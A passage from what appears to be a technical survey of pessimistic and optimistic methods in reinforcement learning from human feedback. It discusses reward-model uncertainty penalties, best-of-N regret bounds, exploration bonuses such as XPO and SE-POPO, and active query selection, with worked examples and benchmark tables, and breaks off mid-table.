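Hahami and colleagues offer λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default that saves developers from tuning λ. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the strength of the opponent's penalty and the strength of the KL penalty are separate quantities, which they acknowledge setting equal for simplicity. In practice, a λ that works can be far from the formula's value. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning and got good results with β = 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50.

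The normal approximation is also inaccurate when β is small. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3 with β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −2.84, but the mean minus variance/(2β) gives −19, far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. The paper reports no experiments, so its value is in making each rule's assumptions explicit.

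### Penalising the policy as a whole

Penalising responses one at a time can be too harsh. If the comparisons leave it unclear how much judges value humour, the reward model may be overrating funny responses or serious ones, but it cannot be overrating both. A penalty on each response still marks down both kinds.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid this with a method called AdvPO, which needs only one reward model. The last layer of a reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, its embedding e, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The method treats the embeddings as reliable and the weights as uncertain. The uncertainty about a response is then

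U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M is built from the embeddings of all the responses in the training comparisons and b depends on the chosen level of confidence. If the training data contain n responses whose embeddings point in the same direction as e, and all have length 1, U is roughly b/√n. If no training response points that way, U is much larger.

AdvPO looks for the policy that does best under the worst plausible weights, with the same weights applied to every response. It measures the policy's reward relative to a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The penalty is b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g), which penalises the policy only for differing from the references, on average, in directions that the data cover poorly. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is less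 conservative than penalising each response separately.

The AdvPO paper tests the method on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, with reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 and human judges compared the outputs. On summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO in 75% of comparisons and lost 18%. Against a version that used the same uncertainty estimate but penalised each response separately, it won 67% and lost 30%. Much of AdvPO's lead over ordinary PPO came from its use of reference responses. When PPO used them too, without any pessimism, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%. On dialogue, where the references were of mixed quality, AdvPO won 35.5% of the same comparison and lost 25%, with many ties.

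### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take a route that needs neither an ensemble nor embeddings. Their analysis uses two quantities. One is ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the base policy. The other is a coverage coefficient C, which compares the base policy with some good policy π*:

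C = the average, over responses y drawn from π*, of π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)

If π* picks evenly from the best tenth of the base policy's responses, C is 10. A smaller C means better coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that

regret of best-of-N ≤ C/N + ε · √N

The term C/N reflects the risk that none of the N samples is good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The term ε√N reflects the reward model's errors. Best-of-N makes any given response at most N times as likely as under the base policy, so the mean squared error among the responses it returns can be as high as N · ε², whose square root is ε√N.

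If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the bound is lowest at about N = 160, where it equals 0.06 + 0.13 = 0.19. It rises to 0.33 at N = 1,000 and to 1 at N = 10,000. Since 1 is the largest regret possible, the bound guarantees nothing at that point.

Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which the regret of best-of-N actually grows like ε√N, which the upper bound alone does not prove. They also showed that carefully tuning N cannot fully solve this. For any N, there is a problem with good coverage on which the regret is at least on the order of ε^(2/3), or about 0.05 when ε is 0.01. No method can guarantee a regret below about ¼ · ε√C, but that limit is much lower when C is small. Best-of-N falls short because it needs a larger N to find better responses, but keeping N small is its only way to limit the damage from the reward model's errors.

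Their replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It changes the penalty from KL divergence to chi-squared divergence, which is ½ · (C_π − 1), where C_π is the coverage coefficient of the new policy itself. With γ for the strength of this penalty, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − t) / γ)

The threshold t is set so that the probabilities add up to one, and responses that score below it get zero probability. Above the threshold, the weight rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. This is because the marginal penalty for making a response more likely grows linearly with its probability under chi-squared, but only logarithmically under KL.

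The difference between the two penalties matters most for rare responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 scores 1 and all the others score 0. Optimizing the policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 raises the rare response's probability from 0.01% to 69%, while a chi-squared penalty of γ = 0.1 lets it rise only to 0.11%. The chi-squared penalty therefore prevents most of the harm if the high score is a mistake, but it also gives up nearly all of the possible gain if the score is right.

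This counts as pessimism because, by a standard inequality, the reward model's average absolute error under any policy π is at most ε · √C_π. Penalising C_π therefore penalises a policy for how large that error could be. In effect, the method treats a response as uncertain if the base policy rarely produces it.

To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws N responses from the base policy and uses them to estimate t. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts. Again leaving out constants, its guarantee is

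regret ≤ ε√C + γC + ε²/γ

The best choice is γ = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to ε√C. In the example each is 0.032, for a total of about 0.095, half the best figure for best-of-N. Up to a constant, this matches the best guarantee any method can achieve. The guarantee holds for every N above roughly 1/γ, or 316 in the example, so drawing more samples never weakens it. But the best γ depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

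Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of about 1,000 school-level mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, for N = 8,192 and two of their four reward models, the smallest (OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters) and the largest (ARMO).

| Base policy | OASST, pessimistic | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO, pessimistic | ARMO, best-of-N |
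|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 | −3.1 | +4.8 | +5.9 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N did worse than not searching, and pessimism prevented this every time. With the strong one, best-of-N scored higher than pessimism for all four base policies, although only the gap for Mistral-7B is clearly larger than the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism somewhat, because the researchers tuned γ but not N. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well. They expected this for tasks with right and wrong answers, because in their theory a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal on such tasks. A small test on open-ended questions was too noisy to show which method was better.

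In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) examine how pessimism can hurt results when the reward model is good. They call best-of-N "optimistic" because it trusts high scores, although it adds no bonus for uncertainty. Their method adjusts the penalty for each prompt, making it more chi-squared-like when many sampled responses score near the maximum and more KL-like when top scores are rare. It moves towards KL in the second case because the chi-squared penalty gives weights that rise linearly with the score, which barely separates an outstanding response from a good one.

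In tests with N up to 1,024, the accuracy of best-of-N often rose and then fell, while the method of Huang and colleagues stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic one and avoided the decline. But it uses only the scores, so it would treat an accurate and an inaccurate reward model alike if their scores had the same distribution. Its estimates are also unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples.

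### Why not simply choose B?

Suppose the means and standard deviations for A, B and C correctly describe what the developer should believe. The developer will pick once, gets no further feedback and wants the highest expected reward. B is then the right choice, because its expected reward is 1.2 and A's is 1.0. The standard deviations are irrelevant, and a pessimist who picks A gets 0.2 less reward on average. The optimiser's curse doesn't change this, because correct beliefs already allow for it.

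Some researchers in offline reinforcement learning have drawn this conclusion. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds agents on a neutral Bayesian principle that neither penalizes nor rewards uncertainty. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats untried actions as uncertain rather than bad, and cites results in which policies that adapt as they act beat fixed ones. However, adapting requires feedback along the way, which a language model does not get when it gives a single answer.

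Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism. There are three plausible justifications, and the most common is that the scores are raw estimates that nobody has shrunk towards the average. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One response scores 1.5 with an error of 0.3, and another scores 1.8 with an error of 1. Proper shrinkage changes the scores to 1.38 and 0.90, which reverses their order. Subtracting a penalty of σ²/2, where σ is the error, gives 1.46 and 1.30, which also reverses it. Pessimism is only a rough substitute for shrinkage, because shrinkage raises below-average scores and pessimism lowers them further, but both lower the high scores that matter in a search. If the scores are already properly shrunk, however, adding a penalty corrects for the same problem twice.

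The developer's beliefs may also be wrong in ways the standard deviations do not capture. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, and a search will tend to find it. The imagined opponent in the derivation by Hahami and colleagues represents this risk by changing the beliefs themselves. But a penalty based on the ensemble's disagreement cannot catch an error that all five share.

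Finally, bad outcomes may matter more than good ones. For a medical chatbot, avoiding a harmful answer may matter more than occasionally giving a brilliant one. A has practically no chance of a true reward below zero, while B has a 12% chance and C a 35% chance. The pessimistic formula also exactly describes this aversion to bad outcomes. Someone who values a reward r at −exp(−r/β), with β = 1, would be indifferent between taking B and receiving a certain reward of 0.70. Here β measures how much the developer dislikes risk, and there is no reason for it to equal the strength of the KL penalty.

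Worst-case guarantees do not settle whether pessimism is better, though researchers often cite them in its favour. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied rules that score each option by its average past reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of observations of that option. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy and a positive α is optimistic. Over a wide range of α, all these rules have the same worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor. The worst case depends on the least-observed option, which an optimistic rule may pick when it is bad and a pessimistic rule may ignore when it is good.

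Pessimism does well if the data cover at least one good option thoroughly, but optimism does better if the data cover the bad options and miss the good ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that the second situation is much rarer when there are many options. If chance decides which options are well covered, their regret bound for pessimism is better than their bound for optimism at least 99% of the time with 100 options. This compares bounds, not actual regret, though their simulations include clear examples of both situations. Comparisons collected on responses from a competent base policy should usually include some good responses, which favours pessimism. If the base policy almost never produces an excellent response, the comparisons will usually miss the best options, which favours optimism.

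### The candidate that never gets a chance

The main objection to pessimism is that it can prevent the model from learning about the candidates it is unsure of. C has the lowest mean, but about a 30% chance of being the best of the three. A pessimistic search ranks it last because so little is known about it. If the search also decides which responses judges see, they never compare C with anything, so its standard deviation stays at 1.6 and the penalty keeps it last.

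Pessimists can reply that, without new labels, nobody would discover that C was good anyway. Picking C does not improve a fixed reward model, and C's expected reward is only 0.6, so it is a poor choice. This reply holds in the setting where most of the evidence was collected. Coste and colleagues, for example, gathered all their comparisons before the search began, and they left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining the reward models on new judgments.

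When new labels are available, the reply applies only to choosing what to deploy. A developer can give users A and still send C to a judge. Buckman and colleagues make the same distinction, treating pessimism as a principle for exploiting what is already known and optimism as the corresponding principle for exploration.

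## Optimism: trying candidates the model is unsure of

An optimistic search raises each candidate's score, by more when the reward model has less evidence about it. If two responses get the same score from the model, the search tries the one less like those judges have already compared. The idea comes from research on bandit problems, where it is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. It depends on someone judging the responses the search tries.

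### Why feedback changes the argument

The case for pessimism rests on overrated responses doing more harm than underrated ones. When the search gets feedback from judges, underrated responses do more harm. If the reward model overrates a poor response, the search picks it, judges prefer something else, and the next version of the model scores it lower, so the mistake uses up a few comparisons. If the model underrates an excellent response, the mistake isn't corrected, because the response never reaches a judge, like C under a pessimistic search. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe optimism as worthwhile either way, because the search gets a high reward if the optimistic estimate is right and learns something useful if it is wrong.

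Reversing the signs in Hahami and colleagues' formula gives an optimistic score of μ + σ²/(2β). With β = 1, this score reverses the ranking of A, B and C.

| Candidate | Mean | Bonus, σ²/2 | Optimistic score | Share using the mean | Share using the optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 35% | 19% |
| B | 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 42% | 37% |
| C | 0.6 | 1.28 | 1.88 | 23% | 44% |

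C wins for any β below 1.3. If a single trial revealed a candidate's true reward exactly, the developer could test C, keep it if it beat B's mean of 1.2, and otherwise go back to B, for an expected reward of 1.58. Testing B first gives 1.51, and testing A gives 1.22. C is therefore the most useful candidate to test, though only slightly more than B. If live users rather than paid annotators read the response, trying C instead of B also lowers the expected reward of that trial by 0.6, and the developer needs about eight later choices to make up the loss.

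### Robots that seek out disagreement

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried optimism on simulated robot arms that learn to open drawers, unlock doors and close windows. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same comparisons. At every step the agent receives

(mean of the three scores) + w · (standard deviation of the three scores)

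The weight w starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training, so the agent explores early and exploits later. The bonus is small. With w = 0.05, candidates A, B and C would score 1.01, 1.25 and 0.68, so B would still rank first. But a robot receives the bonus at every step, so small differences can add up.

The researchers replaced the human teacher with a script that compared 50-step clips by their true reward and made no mistakes. They added RUNE to PEBBLE, an existing algorithm that already used three reward models and showed the teacher the clips on which those models disagreed. RUNE therefore changed what the agent did but not how the system chose clips for judging. The table gives final success rates for the smaller of the two budgets tested on each task. For button pressing, the researchers used a different base algorithm.

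| Task | Comparisons | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

The bonus never lowered the average success rate in any of the 14 combinations of task and budget. But each average covers only five runs, and the runs varied a lot. For closing a door, the baseline's 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The improvement to 100% may therefore reflect a single run, so the consistent direction across tasks is better evidence than any one result. Some of the gain also comes from exploring at all, since bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states,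 which ignore the reward models, sped up learning too, though by less than RUNE did.

### Optimism as one extra term

Ensembles take a lot of compute when each reward model has billions of parameters. Theorists had another approach, finding the most optimistic reward function that still fits the data, but the computation was usually intractable. In 2024, three groups independently found nearly the same shortcut for language models: VPO (Cen and colleagues), SELM (Shenao Zhang and colleagues), and XPO (Xie and colleagues).

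The shortcut begins with the fitting of the reward model. For any reward function r, let

V(r) = the maximum over policies π of { (average of r under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base) }

This is how well a search could do if r were correct. An ordinary fit looks for the r that best explains the judges' choices. An optimistic fit maximises

(log-probability of the judges' choices under r) + α · [ V(r) − (average of r under π_base) ]

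where α sets the strength of the optimism. When several reward functions explain the choices about equally well, the second term favours one under which some policy could do very well. Without the subtraction, adding the same constant to every score would raise V(r) for free.

Maximising this directly would mean finding the best policy for every reward function under consideration. The identity behind DPO avoids that work. If π is the best policy for r, then for every response y

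V(r) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

Averaging both sides over responses from the base policy gives

V(r) − (average of r under π_base) = −β · (average of log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] under π_base)

The base policy's own probabilities are fixed, so the bonus grows as π gives less probability to responses that the base policy writes. XPO therefore minimises

(DPO loss) + α · (sum of log π(ỹ|x) over responses ỹ drawn from the base policy)

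with α now absorbing β. In code, this changes one line of DPO. The new term pushes down everything the base policy tends to write, and the DPO loss resists wherever judges have preferred those responses. The right-hand side of the equation above also equals β · KL(π_base ‖ π). The bonus therefore rewards distance from the base policy, measured in the opposite direction from the usual penalty.

Suppose a base policy writes a common response 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, with β = 1. The bonus is 0.29 if the rare response is 2 points better, 0.11 if it is 2 points worse, and zero if the two are equally good. When the comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, the optimistic fit favours the first, for which the best policy writes the rare response 45% of the time. Judges then see the rare response often enough to tell which case is true.

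In each round of XPO, the current policy writes one response and the base policy writes another. A judge compares them, and the developer refits the policy to all the comparisons so far.

### What XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues first prove that plain online DPO can fail. This method draws both responses from the current policy and has no bonus, so it explores only through the policy's own randomness. In their example there are just two responses, and the base policy gives the better one very little probability. With a fixed positive probability, every policy that the method produces falls at least 1/8 short of the best penalised reward for as long as

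M ≤ ½ · exp(1/(8β))

That is six comparisons with β = 0.05, about 134,000 with β = 0.01, and 36 billion with β = 0.005.

For XPO they prove a bound that does not blow up as β shrinks. Let R be the range of the true rewards and L the logarithm of the number of policies under consideration. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors that grow only in proportion to the rewards,

regret ≤ e^(2R) · √(C* · L / M)

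The coverability coefficient, C*, is the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/C* of the probability that any policy under consideration gives it. In the two-response example, an even split gives C* = 2, however rarely the base policy writes the better response. Earlier guarantees depended on the base policy's coverage, which can be exponentially worse.

The guarantee assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policies under consideration include the best one, and that none of them changes the log-probability of a response by more than a fixed amount. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, but the new term makes the loss non-convex, so training may stop somewhere else. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β shrinks. If policies can put their probability on any response, C* can be as large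 as the number of possible responses, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Optimism may also be unnecessary, since proofs covered later show that a greedy search can learn efficiently under a KL penalty.

### When the same side always wins

The factor e^(2R) is a serious weakness, and it comes from the flattening of the logistic function at large gaps in reward. A small error in the win rate becomes an error in reward of about

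(error in the win rate) / (slope of the logistic function)

The slope is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so the same error in the win rate causes about 4,300 times as much error in the estimated gap when the gap is 10.

XPO runs into this problem as its policy improves. It always compares the new policy's response with one from the base policy, and the new policy's response comes to win almost every time. The comparisons then give little information about how to improve the policy further.

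Chen and colleagues fix this with SE-POPO, which changes the opponent in stages. New responses compete against the base policy in the first stage, and against the policy produced by the previous stage in each later one. The bonus rewards a high predicted chance of beating the opponent instead of a high predicted reward.

The proof has two steps. First, if the opponent is far worse than the best response, the best response beats it almost always. A stage that gets close to that win rate therefore produces a policy that wins well over half the time, so its reward exceeds the opponent's by at least a constant. After about R stages, the opponent is nearly as good as the best response. Second, once no response under comparison beats the opponent's by more than 1 point of reward, a shortfall in win rate corresponds to a shortfall in reward at most 20R times as large, which removes the exponential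 factor.

The number of comparisons needed to bring the regret below ε grows like R⁷/ε² for SE-POPO and like e^(4R)/ε² in XPO's bound. For R = 10, R⁷ is ten million and e^(4R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. These figures omit constants and other factors, and even R⁷ is far too large to guide how many comparisons to collect. The main version of SE-POPO's proof also assumes that win rates are linear in a set of known features. In practice, Chen and colleagues dropped half of the bonus because computing that half required slow sampling during training. They proved that dropping it changes little when β is small.

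They also tested the choice of opponent separately, using online DPO without a bonus. When the opponent was always the base policy, the distribution of rewards barely moved between the second and third rounds. When both responses came from the latest policy, the distribution kept improving.

### A bonus that favours the familiar

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a different fault in the published theory. They proved that, under a KL penalty, a bonus of V(r) with no average reward subtracted has no effect on the policy. The fit can increase the bonus by adding a constant to every score, which doesn't change the best policy.

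With other penalties, the same bonus discourages exploration. Suppose the developer penalises forward KL, which is KL(π_base ‖ π). The bonus, written in terms of the policy, is then −KL(π_base ‖ π), up to constants. This is the XPO term with its sign reversed, and it is highest when the policy equals the base policy. Li and colleagues prove that the bonus pulls the policy back to the base policy under a wide family of penalties, including the chi-squared penalty. A developer who added the bonus to get exploration as well as the chi-squared penalty's protection against overoptimisation could end up exploring less.

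The proof does not apply to the term XPO uses, because subtracting the base policy's average reward rules out the free constant. Li and colleagues also show that the implemented versions of XPO, SELM and VPO meet their definition of optimism. The fault matters mainly to anyone who uses the theory's formula as written or extends it to other penalties.

Under their definition, a bonus must encourage a response less as past policies produce it more often. How often past policies would have produced a given text is hard to compute, so they use the base policy's probability instead. Their General Exploratory Bonus is a family of terms that satisfy this condition under many penalties. The simplest, for a KL penalty, subtracts the policy's own probability of each response drawn from the base policy. They apply it only to responses that lost their comparison, so that it never lowers the probability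 of one that a judge preferred. Policies trained this way wrote more responses that the base policy rarely produces, but the text was hardly more varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% for plain DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% with the bonus.

In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) add the uncertainty directly to the score as a bonus. The bonus for a pair of responses is large if two reward functions can largely agree on every pair that judges have compared but still disagree strongly on this one. They prove that total regret grows like log M, where M is the number of comparisons, for a family of penalties that includes both directions of KL and a mixture of KL and chi-squared, though not chi-squared alone. As M rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, log M doubles, while √M grows 32-fold. The constant multiplying log M increases as the penalty gets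 weaker, so the result is least helpful for searches that stray far from the base policy. Computing the bonus also requires solving a hard optimisation problem in every round, so Wu and colleagues propose a second method without it.

### Comparing the wrong pair

Even when a correct bonus leads the search to uncertain responses, pairing them badly can waste comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can happen in VPO, which measures every reward relative to a fixed baseline but draws both responses from the current policy.

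The example has three responses. X has a true reward of 1, Y and Z have 0, and the base policy makes all three equally likely. Suppose the baseline is X. With probability 4/9, neither response in the first comparison is X, so the result gives no information about how X compares with the others. The most optimistic interpretation of the data is then that Y and Z are far better than X, which has not been tried. The optimistic method's next policy therefore produces almost only Y and Z, judges compare those two again, and the uncertainty about X remains.

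If rewards can range over 1 point and β = 0.1, the policy gives X a probability below 1 in 22,000. Whatever the value of α, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point short of the best penalised reward for 11,000 rounds, or for 240 million rounds if β = 0.05.

XPO and SELM do better here because they draw one response from the baseline, which for them is the base policy. Li and Yan construct a second example for this design, in which the base policy nearly always writes a terrible response and occasionally writes one of two good ones. Both good responses beat the terrible one every time, so no one can tell from the judges' answers which good response is better. These comparisons again fall on the flat part of the logistic curve, which is consistent with the e^(2R) in XPO's guarantee. The proven loss is also much smaller, at 0.01 points with a probability of at least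 1/64.

To fix this, Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and use the latest policy as the baseline for the bonus. The baseline then improves along with the search, and the comparisons measure the differences that the bonus depends on. They prove that total regret grows like M^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factors. For β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.5 of a square root. But the proof covers only a fixed list of responses to a single prompt, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length. A language model's list would be enormous, and the paper has no experiments showing how the method works in that setting.

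SE-POPO, Wu and colleagues' method, and Li and Yan's method all compare new responses with those of a recent policy instead of the original one. A bonus only helps identify which responses are worth trying, and the value of trying one depends heavily on the response it is compared with. The next section covers research on how to choose these pairs.

### Measuring what past comparisons cover

None of the one-line bonuses depends on what judges have already seen. XPO lowers the probability of the base policy's responses with the same strength whether judges have compared ten of them or ten thousand, and relies on the comparison data to counteract this. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a bonus called DEPO that does depend on what judges have seen.

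DEPO represents each response by averaging the base model's internal activations over the text and compressing the result to 512 numbers. It represents a comparison as the difference between the two responses' lists of numbers. The bonus is essentially AdvPO's penalty with the sign reversed, so it is larger when past comparisons poorly cover the direction of that difference. The regret bound improves when the comparisons cover all directions well, but it still grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

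The version of DEPO that the researchers ran departs from this idea. It sums the bonus over past comparisons to avoid sampling new responses during training. The uncertainty in each comparison is a fixed number inside a logistic function, so it can change only how strongly that comparison affects the policy. While the policy is still close to the base policy, a larger uncertainty weakens that effect because the logistic function flattens out. DEPO's comparisons still covered more directions than plain DPO's (81% against 73% on a measure of effective dimension), but the theory does not clearly explain why.

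### How much the bonus adds

In most of the experiments on language models, researchers start from a model with about 8 billion parameters, run three rounds of online training with a reward model as the judge, and then repeat the training with a bonus. AlpacaEval, the most common test, uses GPT-4 to estimate how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, with a correction for length. The table compares each bonus with plain online DPO.

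| Source | Test | Before training | Plain online DPO | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 (XPO) |
| Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 10.2 | 36.1 | 38.2 (XPO), 40.1 (SE-POPO) |
| Zhang and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 10.2 | 36.1 | 41.6 (DEPO) |
| Li and colleagues | AlpacaEval | not given | 25.7 | 24.9 to 28.3 (three bonuses) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Programming, medium difficulty | 3.8 | 14.5 | 18.8 (DEPO) |
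| Li and colleagues | Hard mathematics, 16 attempts | not given | 56.9 | 61.9 to 62.8 (three bonuses) |

Plain online training accounts for most of the gain on AlpacaEval. It gained 26 points in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, where XPO added another 2 and SE-POPO another 4. DEPO added 5, about a fifth of the gain from plain training. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating the training with a different random seed can shift scores on chat benchmarks by 3 or 4 points, so their own 2-point lead could be chance. Zhang and colleagues report error margins of about 0.6 points, which would make DEPO's lead convincing. However, their scores for DPO, XPO and SE-POPO match the earlier ones to within 0.04 points. Fresh training runs with those margins would be expected to differ much more, so these scores add little independent evidence about the older methods.

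The gains nearly vanish when the same reward model is used for both training and testing. On new prompts of the kind used in training, the win rate over the starting model was 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. Chen and colleagues argue that this is the more realistic test, since the people whose preferences guide training are usually the people the model will serve. By that standard, their evidence for the bonus is weak. The trained models' answers were also about 4% longer with either bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus pushing down the log-probability of sampled text, which tends to favour longer answers.

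Independent comparisons do not always favour optimism either. When Li and colleagues tested the older methods, XPO and VPO both won slightly less often than plain DPO on a Llama model, while XPO won slightly more often than DPO on a Mistral model. More sampling can also provide some of the benefit of a bonus. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a model that Dong and colleagues trained without a bonus, on the best and worst of several samples, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.4 for XPO. However, it used four times as many generated responses and did worse than XPO on a second chat benchmark.

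The strength of the bonus has to be tuned carefully. DEPO's win rate on new prompts was 74.1% at the best setting. Doubling the bonus or cutting it to a tenth lowered the win rate to 72.4%, about the same as plain DPO.

Optimism helped more on problems that the base policy rarely solved. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the base policy could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, using an automatic checker instead of a reward model, then gave the trained models 16 attempts at each problem in three benchmarks. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, the model trained with plain DPO solved 58%, and those trained with bonuses solved 65% to 66%. On the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, plain DPO reached 23% and the bonus versions 28% to 29%. In theory, a bonus should matter most on such problems, because good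 responses exist but the base policy seldom writes them. However, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds favours a model that makes more varied guesses, and Li and colleagues do not report how often a single attempt was right.

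## Choosing comparisons for what they teach

The methods in the last section add an exploration bonus to the policy's training objective. Other researchers train the policy only to score well, and explore by using a separate rule to choose which pairs of responses judges will compare. This separation suits developers who pay annotators, because a judge can assess an odd response without the policy having to learn to produce it.

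### Robots that asked for rankings

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, worked on swarms of small robots, for which nobody could write down a reward or demonstrate the right behaviour. An expert could, however, say which of two behaviours looked better. In each round, the robot demonstrated a behaviour, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, a learning algorithm used the rankings to estimate each behaviour's value, and the robot searched for a new behaviour to demonstrate. The search maximised the estimated value plus a bonus for differing from all earlier demonstrations. The weight on this bonus grew after a success and shrank after failures.

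Such a bonus treats all novelty alike. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced it with a rule based on what the expert's answer would be worth. The expert compares each new behaviour x with the best one so far, and the robot keeps the winner. If the expert always picks the better of the two, the robot ends up with the larger reward, so the rule chooses the x with the highest

expected utility of selection = average of max(r(x), r(best so far))

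The average runs over all reward functions consistent with the expert's past rankings. A behaviour that is sure to lose adds nothing, and neither does a near-copy of the current best. A behaviour with a low average reward can still be worth showing if it has some chance of beating the current best by a lot.

The calculation is easy for the three candidates A, B and C, because their estimates are independent and normal. Let δ be the difference between two means and s the square root of the sum of the two variances. Then

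average of the larger reward = (higher mean) · Φ(δ/s) + (lower mean) · Φ(−δ/s) + s · φ(δ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. B has the highest mean, so it counts as the best so far. Comparing it with A gives 1.51, and comparing it with C gives 1.69. Without any comparison, the developer would choose B and expect 1.2. The rule therefore sends C to the expert, and the answer is worth 0.49. If the judge makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the two figures fall to 1.32 and 1.50, but C is still the better challenger.

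Averaging over all consistent reward functions is intractable for a robot. *APRIL* describes each behaviour by the share of time the robot spends in various sensor and motor states, and models the behaviour's reward as a weighted sum of those shares. A new behaviour splits the consistent weights into those that rank it above the current best and those that rank it below. The algorithm represents each group by a single set of weights and roughly estimates each group's probability.

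Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting the dose of a cancer drug over 12 months. A script simulated the expert. On both problems, the method needed about 15 rankings to match an algorithm that had started from an expert demonstration.

Around the same time, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed showing the expert two short clips that start from the same situation, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. In one version, the system draws two policies from its current beliefs and asks about them if they behave differently enough. In another, it generates many questions and picks the one whose answer would, on average, change its beliefs the most. Both versions aim to teach the system as much as possible, whereas *APRIL* counts only information that would improve the final choice.

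### Learning the reward everywhere, or only where it decides something

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. A small grid holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot can take only four steps, which leaves two routes worth considering. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four items, although asking about the apple and the corn is enough to choose the route.

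The general rule follows from how a policy earns its reward. If f₁(s) and f₂(s) are the average numbers of visits that two policies make to a situation s, then

difference in total reward = sum over s of [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] · r(s)

Any situation that both policies visit equally often, like the cherry's square, drops out of the sum. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) uses this in two steps. It first samples several reward functions from the current probability distribution over them, finds a good policy for each, and picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. Then it selects the question whose answer would reduce that uncertainty most.

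In one experiment, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A scripted expert rated 20 clips of behaviour, and the researchers then measured the regret of the resulting policy.

| How the system chose its 20 questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
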